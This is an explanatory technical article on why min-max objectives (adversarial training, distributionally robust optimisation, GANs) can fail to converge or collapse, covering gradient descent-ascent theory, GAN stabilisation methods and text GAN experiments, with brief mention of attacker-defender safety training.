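# Training instability of min-max objectives in large language models

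## What is a min-max objective, and how does it differ from ordinary language model training?

A min-max objective trains a model to minimise a loss while an opponent maximises it. The loss measures how badly the model does on its examples. The opponent can be a search for inputs the model handles badly, a rule that puts extra weight on the hardest data, or a second model that trains as a rival. Developers use min-max objectives when good average behaviour isn't enough. For example, a chatbot that nearly always refuses to help build a weapon still fails if an attacker can find one phrasing that gets an answer.

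Practitioners describe min-max training as prone to oscillate or diverge, too demanding of compute, and dependent on heavy regularisation (extra terms or limits that keep a model from over-optimising its objective). Much of this reputation comes from image generators and small classifiers, and it may or may not apply to large language models. Here, a large language model is a text-generating model with at least one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

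### Average-loss training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. For a text $x$ made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss is

$$\ell(\theta; x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters, and $P_\theta(x_t \mid \dots)$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A token assigned a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, while one assigned 0.001 adds about 6.9. Most modern language models are first trained with this loss (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

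Ordinary training makes the mean of the loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \hat{P}}\,[\ell(\theta; x)]$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the training data and $\mathbb{E}$ is the mean over examples drawn from it. Minimising this mean loss is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or average-loss training. The algorithm, gradient descent, calculates which way to change each parameter to lower the loss, takes a small step that way, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

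A model can have high average accuracy and still fail on a small group of examples. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses MultiNLI, a dataset where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used words like "never" and "nobody" in their contradictions, so a model can score well by treating negation as a sign of contradiction. This shortcut fails most on examples where the second sentence contains a negation but follows from the first, which make up only 1,521 of the 206,175 examples. A model could get all of them wrong and its average accuracy would barely change.

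### The min-max form and its three opponents

The general min-max form adds a second choice to the problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{a \in A} \; L(\theta, a)$$

The letter $a$ is the opponent's choice, $A$ is the set of available choices, and $L(\theta, a)$ is the model's loss with parameters $\theta$ when the opponent picks $a$. The inner maximisation holds $\theta$ fixed and finds the $a$ that gives the highest loss. Training then changes $\theta$ to reduce the loss at that $a$. After this update, a different $a$ may be the worst one, so the search is repeated. The loss function being minimised can therefore change as the model changes, whereas in average-loss training it stays fixed.

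The effect of the objective depends heavily on the size of $A$. If $A$ contains only the option of leaving the data unchanged, the formula reduces to average-loss training. Sagawa and colleagues warn that if $A$ is very broad, training may optimize the model for worst cases that would never occur.

Opponents come in three kinds:

- An altered input: the opponent changes the text, or the internal numbers the network computes from it, to raise the loss (adversarial training). An example is a string of odd characters which, added to a request for malware, gets an answer where the plain request gets a refusal.
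- A data weighting: the opponent decides which examples count most, and the model minimises its loss under the worst weighting in a chosen set (distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO). On MultiNLI, with the data split into predefined groups, the weight would move to whichever group the model currently handles worst, such as the negated sentences that aren't contradictions.
- A second model: the opponent has parameters of its own and learns too. A discriminator, for instance, learns to tell a language model's answers from answers people wrote, while the language model learns to produce answers the discriminator gets wrong.

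### Pretraining, fine-tuning, rewards and the KL penalty

Developers don't train a language model in one go, and a min-max objective can enter at any stage.

Pretraining, the first stage, uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and the objective it minimizes is simply the average loss. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six open models of 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, states that the largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens.

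Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In Lambert's example, a pretrained model asked for the capital of France may continue with more questions about capitals. After fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, it answers "Paris". The loss is still next-token prediction, and only the data has changed.

Reinforcement learning from a reward does not use a fixed target text. The model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer might be a program that checks mathematics or a model of human preferences. If the scorer is fixed, training only maximises the reward, because nothing in the set-up pushes the reward down. The problem becomes min-max when the scorer is a discriminator that keeps learning during the run to lower that reward.

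The KL penalty keeps a model in reinforcement learning close to where it began. With the penalty, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x, y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $x$ a prompt, $y$ the model's answer, $r$ the reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers the model itself writes. It is zero when the two models agree completely, and it grows when the new model favours text the old one found unlikely. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. Most reinforcement learning from human feedback uses this penalty with no opponent anywhere in sight, so a min-max run that needs one isn't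 thereby shown to be unusually fragile.

### What people mean by "unstable"

At least four different complaints go under this word, and the remedies differ.

Non-convergence means that the players keep circling or spiral outwards and never settle. It is the problem most specific to min-max training. A single player taking small enough steps down a fixed loss can't go in circles, because it would have to climb back up to return to its starting point.

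Numerical divergence is a sharp rise in the loss, which in bad cases makes the run useless. *K2-Horizon* counts a spike whenever the loss rises more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median. Some spikes are harmless. One raised the largest model's loss from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training continued. Another raised it from about 0.9 to 5.4 and kept it above 2 for 151 steps, so the run had to restart from a copy saved about 2,100 steps earlier. *COPUS* (2026) describes the same split in recent practice between narrow spikes that recover on their own and wide ones that need a rollback.

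Test scores can also jump between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) saw accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, range over 1.7% across the last 30 checkpoints of ordinary one-billion-parameter runs. In *K2-Horizon*, the 3.7-billion-parameter model's score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell by about 28 points at one checkpoint, with no spike in the loss, and recovered by the next.

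Collapse is a lasting loss of diversity, reasoning or general ability. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) gives a numerical test for models trained to reason briefly. A run has collapsed when its average reasoning falls below a set length (500 tokens on one mathematics benchmark) and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. Requiring the drop to last keeps one bad checkpoint from counting as collapse. Another common sign is a fall in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When entropy nears zero, the model writes almost the same thing every time.

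Two other complaints often accompany these but aren't about instability. The first is that the inner maximisation takes extra computation, even when training goes smoothly. The second is poor generalisation, where a model does well on its training data and badly on new data. Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on MultiNLI to minimise the loss under a worst-case weighting of groups. Accuracy on the worst group was 99.0% in training and 66.4% on the test set. Training didn't oscillate or diverge, and the optimiser minimised the objective as intended. Training on the average loss gave similar worst-group accuracies of 99.9% and 65.7%.

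### Ordinary training fails too

Ordinary language model training runs also go wrong sometimes, so the opponent isn't necessarily the cause when a min-max run fails.

Pretraining the largest model in *K2-Horizon* took 40 rollbacks to earlier checkpoints. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and most restarts from just before the spike spiked again at nearly the same step. Going back about 3,500 steps got training past that point, but new spikes appeared later. Model size doesn't neatly explain the instability, since the 7-billion-parameter model needed 43 rollbacks and the 32-billion-parameter model needed 13 in a run of about the same length. *COPUS* notes that Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM also had roughly 20 loss spikes during training.

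Reinforcement learning has its own failures. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a 104-billion-parameter model on mathematics with and without a KL penalty. Without it, entropy collapsed and the reward crashed. The failure involved a small but growing gap between the probabilities that the software generating answers and the software computing updates gave to the same tokens. With the penalty, training remained stable, and the team could drop the penalty in a later stage, after retraining the base model on shorter versions of its own solutions. But the penalty slowed the collapse and did not prevent it in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), which rewarded models of 1.5 and seven billion parameters for their own certainty.

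In *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders*, Dervishi, Videau and LeCun (2026) scaled up two well-known encoder designs, BERT and ELECTRA. Encoders turn text into vectors for other software to use and don't write anything. BERT learns by filling in hidden tokens, while ELECTRA learns by spotting which tokens a small generator network has replaced. To judge the vectors, they froze each encoder and fitted a simple linear classifier on top, using the GLUE suite of sentence tasks.

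| Encoder | Average GLUE score, about 250 million parameters | One billion parameters | One billion, after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.4 | 63.0 | 64.6 |
| ELECTRA | 76.9 | 66.5 | 80.4 |

BERT and ELECTRA both got worse as they grew larger. Changing the random seed, learning rate and batch size did not fix BERT, whose larger runs also had loss spikes, but different settings raised ELECTRA's score by almost 14 points. The decline was in the usefulness of the frozen vectors, since BERT kept improving with scale when the team fine-tuned the whole network. Even the team's own more robust design failed to converge at two billion parameters until they made its initial random weights smaller.

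The standard recipe trains ELECTRA's generator on ordinary word prediction, with no reward for fooling the encoder, although the setup resembles a contest in which one network makes fakes and the other detects them. Someone who saw only the 66.5 might therefore attribute it to adversarial training, but BERT, which has no second network, also fell.

A failed min-max run should be compared with an ordinary run that uses the same model, data and computing budget but has no opponent. The ordinary run should also get the same amount of tuning, since tuning helped ELECTRA so much. One run of each may not be enough. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that training accuracy fell to zero in a run of Google's small Gemma 4 E2B model, but the collapse did not happen again when the researchers repeated the run with the same seeds.

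### Four grades of evidence

Evidence about min-max training comes from very different systems, so it helps to sort the evidence by how similar each system is to a large language model.

Experiments on large language models count most, particularly those that include a matched run with ordinary training. Experiments on small language models, mostly BERT-sized ones, come second. The billion-parameter encoders of Dervishi and colleagues belong in this second group despite their size, because they don't generate text.

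Evidence from other kinds of model, such as image generators and simulated robots, gives weaker support. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* that one brief jump in the learning rate did permanent damage to a simulated running robot trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, but not to robots trained with two other algorithms. The result is suggestive because developers also use PPO on language models. But the fragility may not transfer, because a robot controller usually starts from random numbers and a language model starts from pretraining, a difference Lambert stresses.

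Theory and toy problems can show that a failure is possible and how it would happen. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) produces a loss spike with just two parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the loss $(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2/2$. The low points form a curved valley whose walls get steeper farther from the origin. With learning rate $\eta$, once $\eta(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ exceeds 2, each step overshoots the valley floor and lands farther up the opposite wall. This mechanism can be checked by hand, but whether it also causes the spikes in large pretraining runs is still an open question.

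## Why can two models trained against each other fail to settle?

Training can fail to converge even in a game where each player has only one parameter. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to minimize $f(x, y) = xy$ while the other chooses $y$ to maximize it. The solution is the Nash equilibrium $x = y = 0$, where neither player can do better by moving alone. The basic min-max algorithm is gradient descent-ascent, in which one player steps down its gradient while the other steps up. It never reaches this equilibrium.

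### The game xy by hand

The slope of $xy$ is $y$ in the $x$ direction and $x$ in the $y$ direction. If both players move at once with learning rate $\eta$, each step is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t$$

Squaring and adding makes the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of 1.01 per step. Starting at (1, 0), the players move to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), and circle the solution about once every 63 steps. Each step is at right angles to the line joining the players to the solution, so it lands slightly farther out. Their distance from the solution grows by a factor of about 1.6 in 100 steps and 145 in 1,000. A lower learning rate slows this growth but doesn't stop it. At 0.01, the players take 1,000 steps to go as far around the solution as they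 did in 100 steps at 0.1, and their distance from it still grows by 5%.

Now let the players take turns, so that $y$ responds to the new $x$:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_{t+1}$$

Alternating the updates stops the growth. Substituting the two updates shows that $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ is constant, so from (1, 0) the distance to the solution stays between about 0.98 and 1.03 forever. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proved that simultaneous steps diverge and that alternating steps stay bounded but never reach the solution.

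A penalty on distance from zero can turn the spiral inwards. A quadratic penalty of strength $\mu$ adds $\mu x^2/2$ to $f$ and subtracts $\mu y^2/2$ from it. Each simultaneous step then multiplies the squared distance from zero by $(1-\eta\mu)^2 + \eta^2$. With $\eta$ and $\mu$ both at 0.1, this factor is 0.9901, so the distance falls to 61% of its starting value after 100 steps and to 0.7% after 1,000.

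Adding the penalty has two drawbacks. The learning rate must stay below about 0.198, whereas $x$ could use any rate below 20 if it were minimising its penalty with no opponent. The penalty can also move the solution. In the game $(x-3)y$, the solution is (3, 0), but the penalised players settle near (2.97, −0.30).

### The eigenvalue test

The same analysis works for games with many parameters. The gradient field gives the direction in which every parameter of both players is about to move, and its Jacobian is the matrix of how each movement changes when one parameter changes. For $xy$ without and with the penalty, the Jacobians are

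$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} -\mu & -1 \\ 1 & -\mu \end{pmatrix}$$

Close to a solution, the motion generally splits into independent components, each with its own eigenvalue $a + bi$. A component shrinks if $a$ is negative and grows if $a$ is positive, while $b$ is how fast it rotates. The plain game has eigenvalues $\pm i$, so its motion is pure rotation. With a penalty of 0.1, the eigenvalues become $-0.1 \pm i$.

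A simultaneous step multiplies each part by $1 + \eta(a + bi)$. The players converge only if this number has a size below 1 for every eigenvalue, which requires a negative $a$ and

$$\eta < \frac{2|a|}{a^2 + b^2}$$

Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, used this condition to explain why GANs (generative adversarial networks, where a generator learns to fool a discriminator) are hard to train. If $a$ is zero and $b$ isn't, no learning rate works. If $a$ is negative but $b$ is much larger in magnitude, only a tiny learning rate works, and training is very slow. Ordinary training has no rotation near a minimum, because its Jacobian is symmetric and a symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues. Training two models against each other breaks this symmetry, because each model's effect on the other has the opposite sign.

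*Towards a Better Understanding and Regularization of GAN Training Dynamics* (Nie and Patel, 2018) showed that the number of steps needed to shrink the error by a constant factor grows with the square of $b/a$. In the paper's simple GAN, which learns the position of a narrow Gaussian cloud, this can take on the order of 10,000 steps.

But rotation does not always make training slow. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies games where each player's own loss curves upwards, as the penalty ensures for $xy$. Near the solution, the number of steps needed is proportional to $\kappa^2$ with simultaneous updates, but only to $\kappa$ with alternating updates. Here $\kappa$ is the condition number, roughly the ratio of the strongest curvature or interaction to the weakest curvature. The worst-case rate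 for alternating updates is no worse than if the players did not interact at all.

### The Dirac-GAN

The game $xy$ may look contrived, but Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same behaviour in about the smallest GAN possible. All the real data sits at the point 0. The generator has one parameter, $\theta$, and always outputs $\theta$. The discriminator also has one parameter, $\psi$, and gives a point $x$ the score $\psi x$, where a high score means "fake". The generator minimises, and the discriminator maximises,

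$$L(\theta, \psi) = f(\psi\theta) + f(0), \qquad f(t) = -\log(1 + e^{-t})$$

Suppose the generator starts to the right of 0. The discriminator raises its slope $\psi$, so points on the right score as more fake, and the generator moves left. The slope is steepest when the generator reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. The discriminator then flattens and reverses its slope, and the generator overshoots 0 again from the left.

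The eigenvalues at the solution are $\pm i/2$, which again means pure rotation. Simultaneous updates move away from the solution at every learning rate, and alternating updates cycle around it. Even with infinitely small steps, $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ stays constant, so large steps aren't the cause of the cycling.

The trouble is that nothing pushes the discriminator's slope back to zero once the generator has matched the data. Instance noise fixes this by adding random Gaussian noise to both the real and the generated points. The two clouds then overlap, and a discriminator with a steep slope makes costly mistakes. A gradient penalty charges the discriminator for its slope directly by subtracting $\gamma\psi^2/2$ from its objective. The eigenvalues become

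$$-\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac{1}{4}}$$

Any positive $\gamma$ makes the real parts of the eigenvalues negative, so the players converge if the learning rate is low enough. The penalty applies to only one player, but it damps the motion of both. At $\gamma = 1$ the rotation disappears. With instance noise, this happens at a variance of 2. Raising $\gamma$ above 1 slows convergence, because one eigenvalue moves back towards zero. At $\gamma = 10$ it is about −0.025, compared with −0.5 at $\gamma = 1$, so with the same small learning rate the final approach to equilibrium takes about 20 times as many steps.

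### Averaging, looking ahead and unequal learning rates

Averaging helps because the centre of an orbit is the solution. With alternating steps of 0.1 on $xy$, starting from (1, 0), the average of the first $t$ points lies within about $20/t$ of the solution. Averaging doesn't help with simultaneous steps, because the average of a growing spiral also grows. The general guarantees assume that the players stay in a bounded region and that the loss is convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising one. Neural networks don't satisfy this, and averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one. Averaging the outputs of all past models avoids that problem, but *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) describes the storage and computation as prohibitive for language models. A moving average of recent parameters needs less of both.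 In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which trains an attacker and a defender language model together, safety scores were better when the training text came from a moving-average copy than when it came from the current model. The paper gives instability from overfitting to recent changes as one possible explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step, calculate the gradients there, return to where they were, and take the real step using the new gradients. On $xy$, each update multiplies the squared distance to the solution by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$, or 0.9901 at a learning rate of 0.1. The 0.1 penalty gave the same contraction, but extragradient doesn't move the solution. It requires two gradient calculations per update. Optimistic methods avoid most of this extra computation by reusing the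 previous gradient for the trial step. The standard proofs assume a convex-concave game, and noisy gradients require further conditions. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games* (2021) notes that earlier analyses of the noisy case covered only special settings. The benefit may also be small in practice. In the GAN experiments of Zhang and colleagues, optimism helped simultaneous updates but not alternating ones.

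A higher learning rate for the opponent lets it nearly finish its inner maximisation before the model moves much, so the model roughly descends a single function, its worst-case loss. This assumes that the opponent has a best response that changes smoothly with the model. The objective $xy$ breaks this assumption because the best $y$ is infinitely large and flips sign with $x$. The growth factor with separate rates is $1 + \eta_x\eta_y$, so only their product matters. Mescheder and colleagues likewise found that using two learning rates didn't help the Dirac-GAN converge. With a penalty of strength $\mu$ on $y$ alone, the ratio does matter. For small steps, the rotation disappears once $\eta_y$ is more than $4/\mu^2$ times $\eta_x$, which is 4 times for a penalty of 1 and 400 times for a penalty of 0.1. *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*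 (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar dependence in a somewhat richer GAN, where the highest safe learning rate for the generator rises with the regularisation on the discriminator.

### Does the theory apply to real networks?

Most of these results are local, meaning they describe how training behaves near a solution but not whether it gets there. The global results usually assume a convex-concave loss, and Nie and Patel showed that even their simple GAN doesn't have one. The theory can also be too pessimistic. WGAN-GP, a popular GAN variant, fails to converge on the Dirac-GAN but has produced good images in practice.

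*A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) tested whether rotation occurs in real GANs. It measured the angle between the gradient field and a straight line through parameter space from the start of training to its best point. If the players are heading directly for the solution, the cosine of this angle changes sign as the line passes the solution. Rotation adds a bump near the solution. The bump appeared for two GAN objectives on toy data, handwritten digits and small photographs, and the Jacobians had large imaginary eigenvalues. Yet many of the runs had reached stable points and made good images. The generators were usually not at a minimum of their own loss, so the players had not reached a Nash equilibrium, and good results didn't seem to require one. This is good evidence that rotation happens in real networks,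 but weaker evidence that it makes training fail.

Language model training differs from the theory in several other ways:

- **Adam**, the usual optimiser, rescales each parameter's step using past gradients, so the fixed-step formulas no longer apply. Gidel and colleagues combined it with extragradient and got better image scores, but gave no convergence proof.
- **Gradient clipping** caps the length of the gradient. If the joint gradient in $xy$ can't exceed 1, simultaneous steps of 0.1 from (1, 0) reach a distance of only 3.3 after 1,000 steps, instead of 145. The players still don't converge, but the blow-up is much milder.
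- **Sampled text** makes the gradients noisy. Noise can hide a slow rotation or look like one.
- **The KL penalty** should damp rotation, much as the quadratic penalty does in $xy$, and it also moves the solution.

Zhou and colleagues come closest to covering the last two. They proved that extragradient with a KL penalty converges in a game where two models compete to write the answer a judge prefers, and that noise in the updates leaves only a bounded error. However, the proof assumes a separate parameter for each possible answer and requires a learning rate below $1/(2N)$ for $N$ possible answers. Ten-token answers from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens give $N = 10^{50}$, so the guarantee offers little help in choosing a learning rate in practice. The method beat competing methods when they trained Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model, but they measured win rates, not rotation.

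### What could be measured in a language model run?

If rotation is the problem, the two players' parameters should circle, and their scores may rise and fall in a regular cycle, with one lagging behind the other. Freezing either player should stop the cycle. Halving both learning rates should roughly double the number of steps per cycle, at least with plain gradient updates. Swings that grow over time would suggest an outward spiral, while steady swings would suggest an orbit. Short fine-tuning runs may end before either pattern is visible, since even the undamped game $xy$ takes about 63 steps to complete one cycle at a learning rate of 0.1.

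Sweeping the ratio of the learning rates would also help show which kind of game the models are playing. Doubling one rate and halving the other leaves the growth rate in the game $xy$ unchanged, but it should change the damping if only one player has curvature.

Existing tools can help diagnose why two models fail to settle. The angle test of Berard and colleagues needs only gradients at points between two checkpoints. *Limited-Memory LRSGA* (2025) estimates the eigenvalues of a GAN run by fitting a linear rule that predicts each set of parameters from the previous one. This method could be practical for language models when developers train only small adapters, which add relatively few parameters to a frozen model.

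No published work appears to have measured this for two language models in training. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proved that a model repeatedly trained on comparisons of its own answers can oscillate forever when preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), the updates are aggressive, and most of the answers come from the current model. Experiments on real preference data were consistent with the theory, but the proofs treat a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, and the model has no separate opponent.

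The most relevant experiment is in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026). A 14-billion-parameter attacker was trained to get harmful answers from a smaller defender, using a version of Adam, clipping and a KL penalty. Tava compared ordinary joint training with two variations, one that froze the defender and one that halved the attacker's learning rate. After 12 rounds of attacker updates, the attacks retained 89% of their original diversity in joint training but only 50% against the frozen defender. Halving the learning rate made little difference to the loss of diversity. If that loss came from the two models continually adapting to each other, freezing one should have reduced it, but the loss was greater. However, each setting was run only once, and Tava measured the diversity of the attacks, not the path of the parameters, so the parameters could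 have rotated without the results showing it.

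## What went wrong in GAN training, and what happened when GANs were tried on text?

In an image GAN, the generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. The original game is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where $x$ is a real image. The discriminator's gradient flows back through the generated image into the generator, so the generator learns which pixels to brighten or darken to look more real.

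### How image GANs fail

*A Systematic Survey of Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists non-convergence, vanishing gradients, mode collapse, overfitting and sensitivity to settings among the known problems with GAN training.

The generator's gradients vanish when the discriminator becomes too accurate early in training. Let $s$ be the discriminator's raw score and $D = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$ its estimated probability that an image is real. In the min-max objective, the generator minimises $\log(1 - D)$, whose slope with respect to $s$ is $-D$. If $D$ is 0.001 for a fake, the slope is only −0.001, so the generator learns very little from its least convincing images. Developers usually have the generator minimise $-\log D$ instead. The slope is then $-(1 - D)$, or −0.999 for the same fake.

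In mode collapse, the generator makes only a few kinds of image. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, attribute this to the discriminator's decision boundary. If a single boundary separates all the real images from all the fakes, the generator can succeed by pushing every fake just past it, without covering the full variety of the data. Mode collapse is commonly tested on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common types of image. An early GAN called DCGAN produced only 99 of the types, and the much later StyleGAN2 produced 940.

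### BigGAN and late collapse

Some GANs train well for a long time and then suddenly collapse. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) report this collapse in BigGAN, which they made by scaling up an existing design. They trained it on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and measured quality with the Inception Score, which is higher when the images are varied and a classifier can recognise what they show.

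| Batch size | Parameters | Steps before collapse | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 81.5 million | No collapse in 1,000,000 | 58.8 |
| 1,024 | 81.5 million | No collapse in 1,000,000 | 63.0 |
| 2,048 | 81.5 million | 732,000 | 76.9 |
| 2,048 | 173.5 million | 295,000 | 93.0 |

Larger batches and wider networks gave better images but earlier collapse. In the final design, a version with 71 million parameters trained for 371,000 steps on average before collapsing, while a wider version with 158 million lasted 165,000. The scores come from checkpoints saved just before the collapse, so the runs that collapsed still produced the best models.

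Limiting the growth of the generator's weights didn't prevent the collapse. A gradient penalty on the discriminator did, but at the recommended strength it cut the Inception Score by 45%. The weakest penalty that still prevented sudden collapse cut it by 20%. Dropout and other regularisers applied to the discriminator lowered performance similarly. Brock and colleagues got better results by letting the collapse happen and using a checkpoint saved beforehand.

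The discriminator had also memorised its training data. It classified over 98% of the training images correctly but only 50–55% of held-out ones, about as good as guessing. Runs on a dataset of 292 million images, over a hundred times as many as ImageNet, stayed stable for many hundreds of thousands of steps, even with models of up to 356 million parameters. This suggests that the instability came from having too little data for the size of the networks, not from size alone. But held-out accuracy was equally poor whichever regulariser the team used, so memorisation may not be enough by itself to cause a collapse.

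### Image GANs in 2025 and 2026

Newer GANs avoid much of the cost that BigGAN paid for stability. Huang and colleagues changed the loss so that the discriminator scores each fake relative to a real image, which means that pushing every fake past a single boundary no longer works. They also penalised the discriminator's gradient on both real and fake images. On StackedMNIST, the results were:

| Loss | Gradient penalty | Image types produced, out of 1,000 |
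|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Real images only | Diverged |
| Relative | Real images only | Diverged |
| Ordinary | Real and fake images | 693 |
| Relative | Real and fake images | 1,000 |

Mescheder and colleagues proved that penalising real images alone is enough near the solution, but these runs started far from it, and the discriminator's gradient on fake images exploded. With both penalties, Huang and colleagues could remove many of StyleGAN2's stabilising tricks and update its architecture. On a dataset of faces, their GAN reached a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. They tested the method on ImageNet only at 64×64 pixels or smaller.

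In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) built GANs from transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to generate 256×256-pixel images. Larger models diverged when trained with a smaller model's learning rate. They fixed this by lowering the learning rate in proportion to the network's width, which keeps the change in output per step roughly constant. Their largest model, with 602 million parameters, reached an FID of 2.18 after 60 passes through ImageNet. The best comparable one-step model of another type scored 3.43 after 240 passes. GANs still seem more sensitive to training settings than diffusion models, which, as Hyun and colleagues point out, can use the same settings across sizes.

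*Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training diverged when a plain GAN used a standard transformer. The paper attributes this to the GAN objective not specifying which image each noise input should produce. Many mappings produce the right overall distribution, so the generator keeps drifting between them. Adding a penalty on the distance between each noise input and its output stabilised training, and the deepest model reached an FID of 1.94. This drift is less of a concern for language models, because the training text determines the right probability for each next token.

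Adversarial losses are also common in diffusion distillation. A diffusion model makes an image or video by removing noise over many steps, and distillation trains a faster model to do this in one or a few steps. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) paired a generator and a discriminator with eight billion parameters each. Training collapsed when they started directly from the diffusion model, so they distilled it first. Without an approximate gradient penalty, training also collapsed. The discriminator's loss fell to zero and the generator produced plates of colour. The generator already used the $-\log D$ loss, so fixing the vanishing slope was not enough to prevent collapse.

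With both measures in place, raters preferred the one-step images to the original 25-step ones for visual fidelity, though not for structure or matching the prompt. The team kept the image model after only 350 adversarial updates, before its quality began to decline.

In *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), adding noise to the discriminator's input images made training much more stable and removed the need for a gradient penalty. *AAD-1* (2026) uses a warm-up stage without the adversarial loss to avoid instability in one-step video generation. Image and video GANs can still collapse, but developers now have several ways to prevent it, even in models with billions of parameters.

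### Why discrete tokens block the gradient

An image generator can use the discriminator's gradient to make small improvements, such as making a pixel 1% brighter. Text doesn't allow such small adjustments, because a point slightly away from the word "cat" usually doesn't correspond to any word. The generator has to choose one token from a fixed set, and the gradient can't pass through that discrete choice.

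Most text GANs get around this by treating the discriminator's score as a reward $R$ and using a policy gradient, the basic method of reinforcement learning:

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)]$$

Here $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the language model generates the text $y$. The formula gives the right gradient on average, but individual estimates can be very noisy.

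Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and only the one with a probability of 0.01 earns a reward of 1. The true gradient with respect to that token's raw score is $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$. A single sample gives an estimate of 0.99 one time in 100 and zero the rest of the time. The standard deviation of this estimate is about ten times the true gradient, so reducing the typical error to 10% of the gradient requires averaging about 9,900 samples. A sentence contains many such choices, and a discriminator that judges only whole sentences doesn't show which choice was good.

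An alternative is to replace each sampled token with a continuous blend of tokens, so that the gradient can pass through. This makes the gradient less noisy but biased.

### Experiments with text GANs

In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) were among the first to train a text GAN with policy gradients. Their generator was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network common before transformers. They first trained it on the average loss and then added the discriminator. To score an unfinished sentence, they had the generator complete it several times and averaged the discriminator's scores for the completions.

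The main SeqGAN test used 10,000 artificial sequences of 20 tokens, generated by a separate LSTM with random weights, called the oracle. Each model's score measured how unlikely its output was under the oracle, so lower is better. SeqGAN scored 8.736, compared with 9.038 for ordinary training and 10.310 for random tokens. In a test with Chinese poems, 70 experts judged SeqGAN's poems to be human work 54% of the time, compared with 42% for ordinary training and 60% for real poems.

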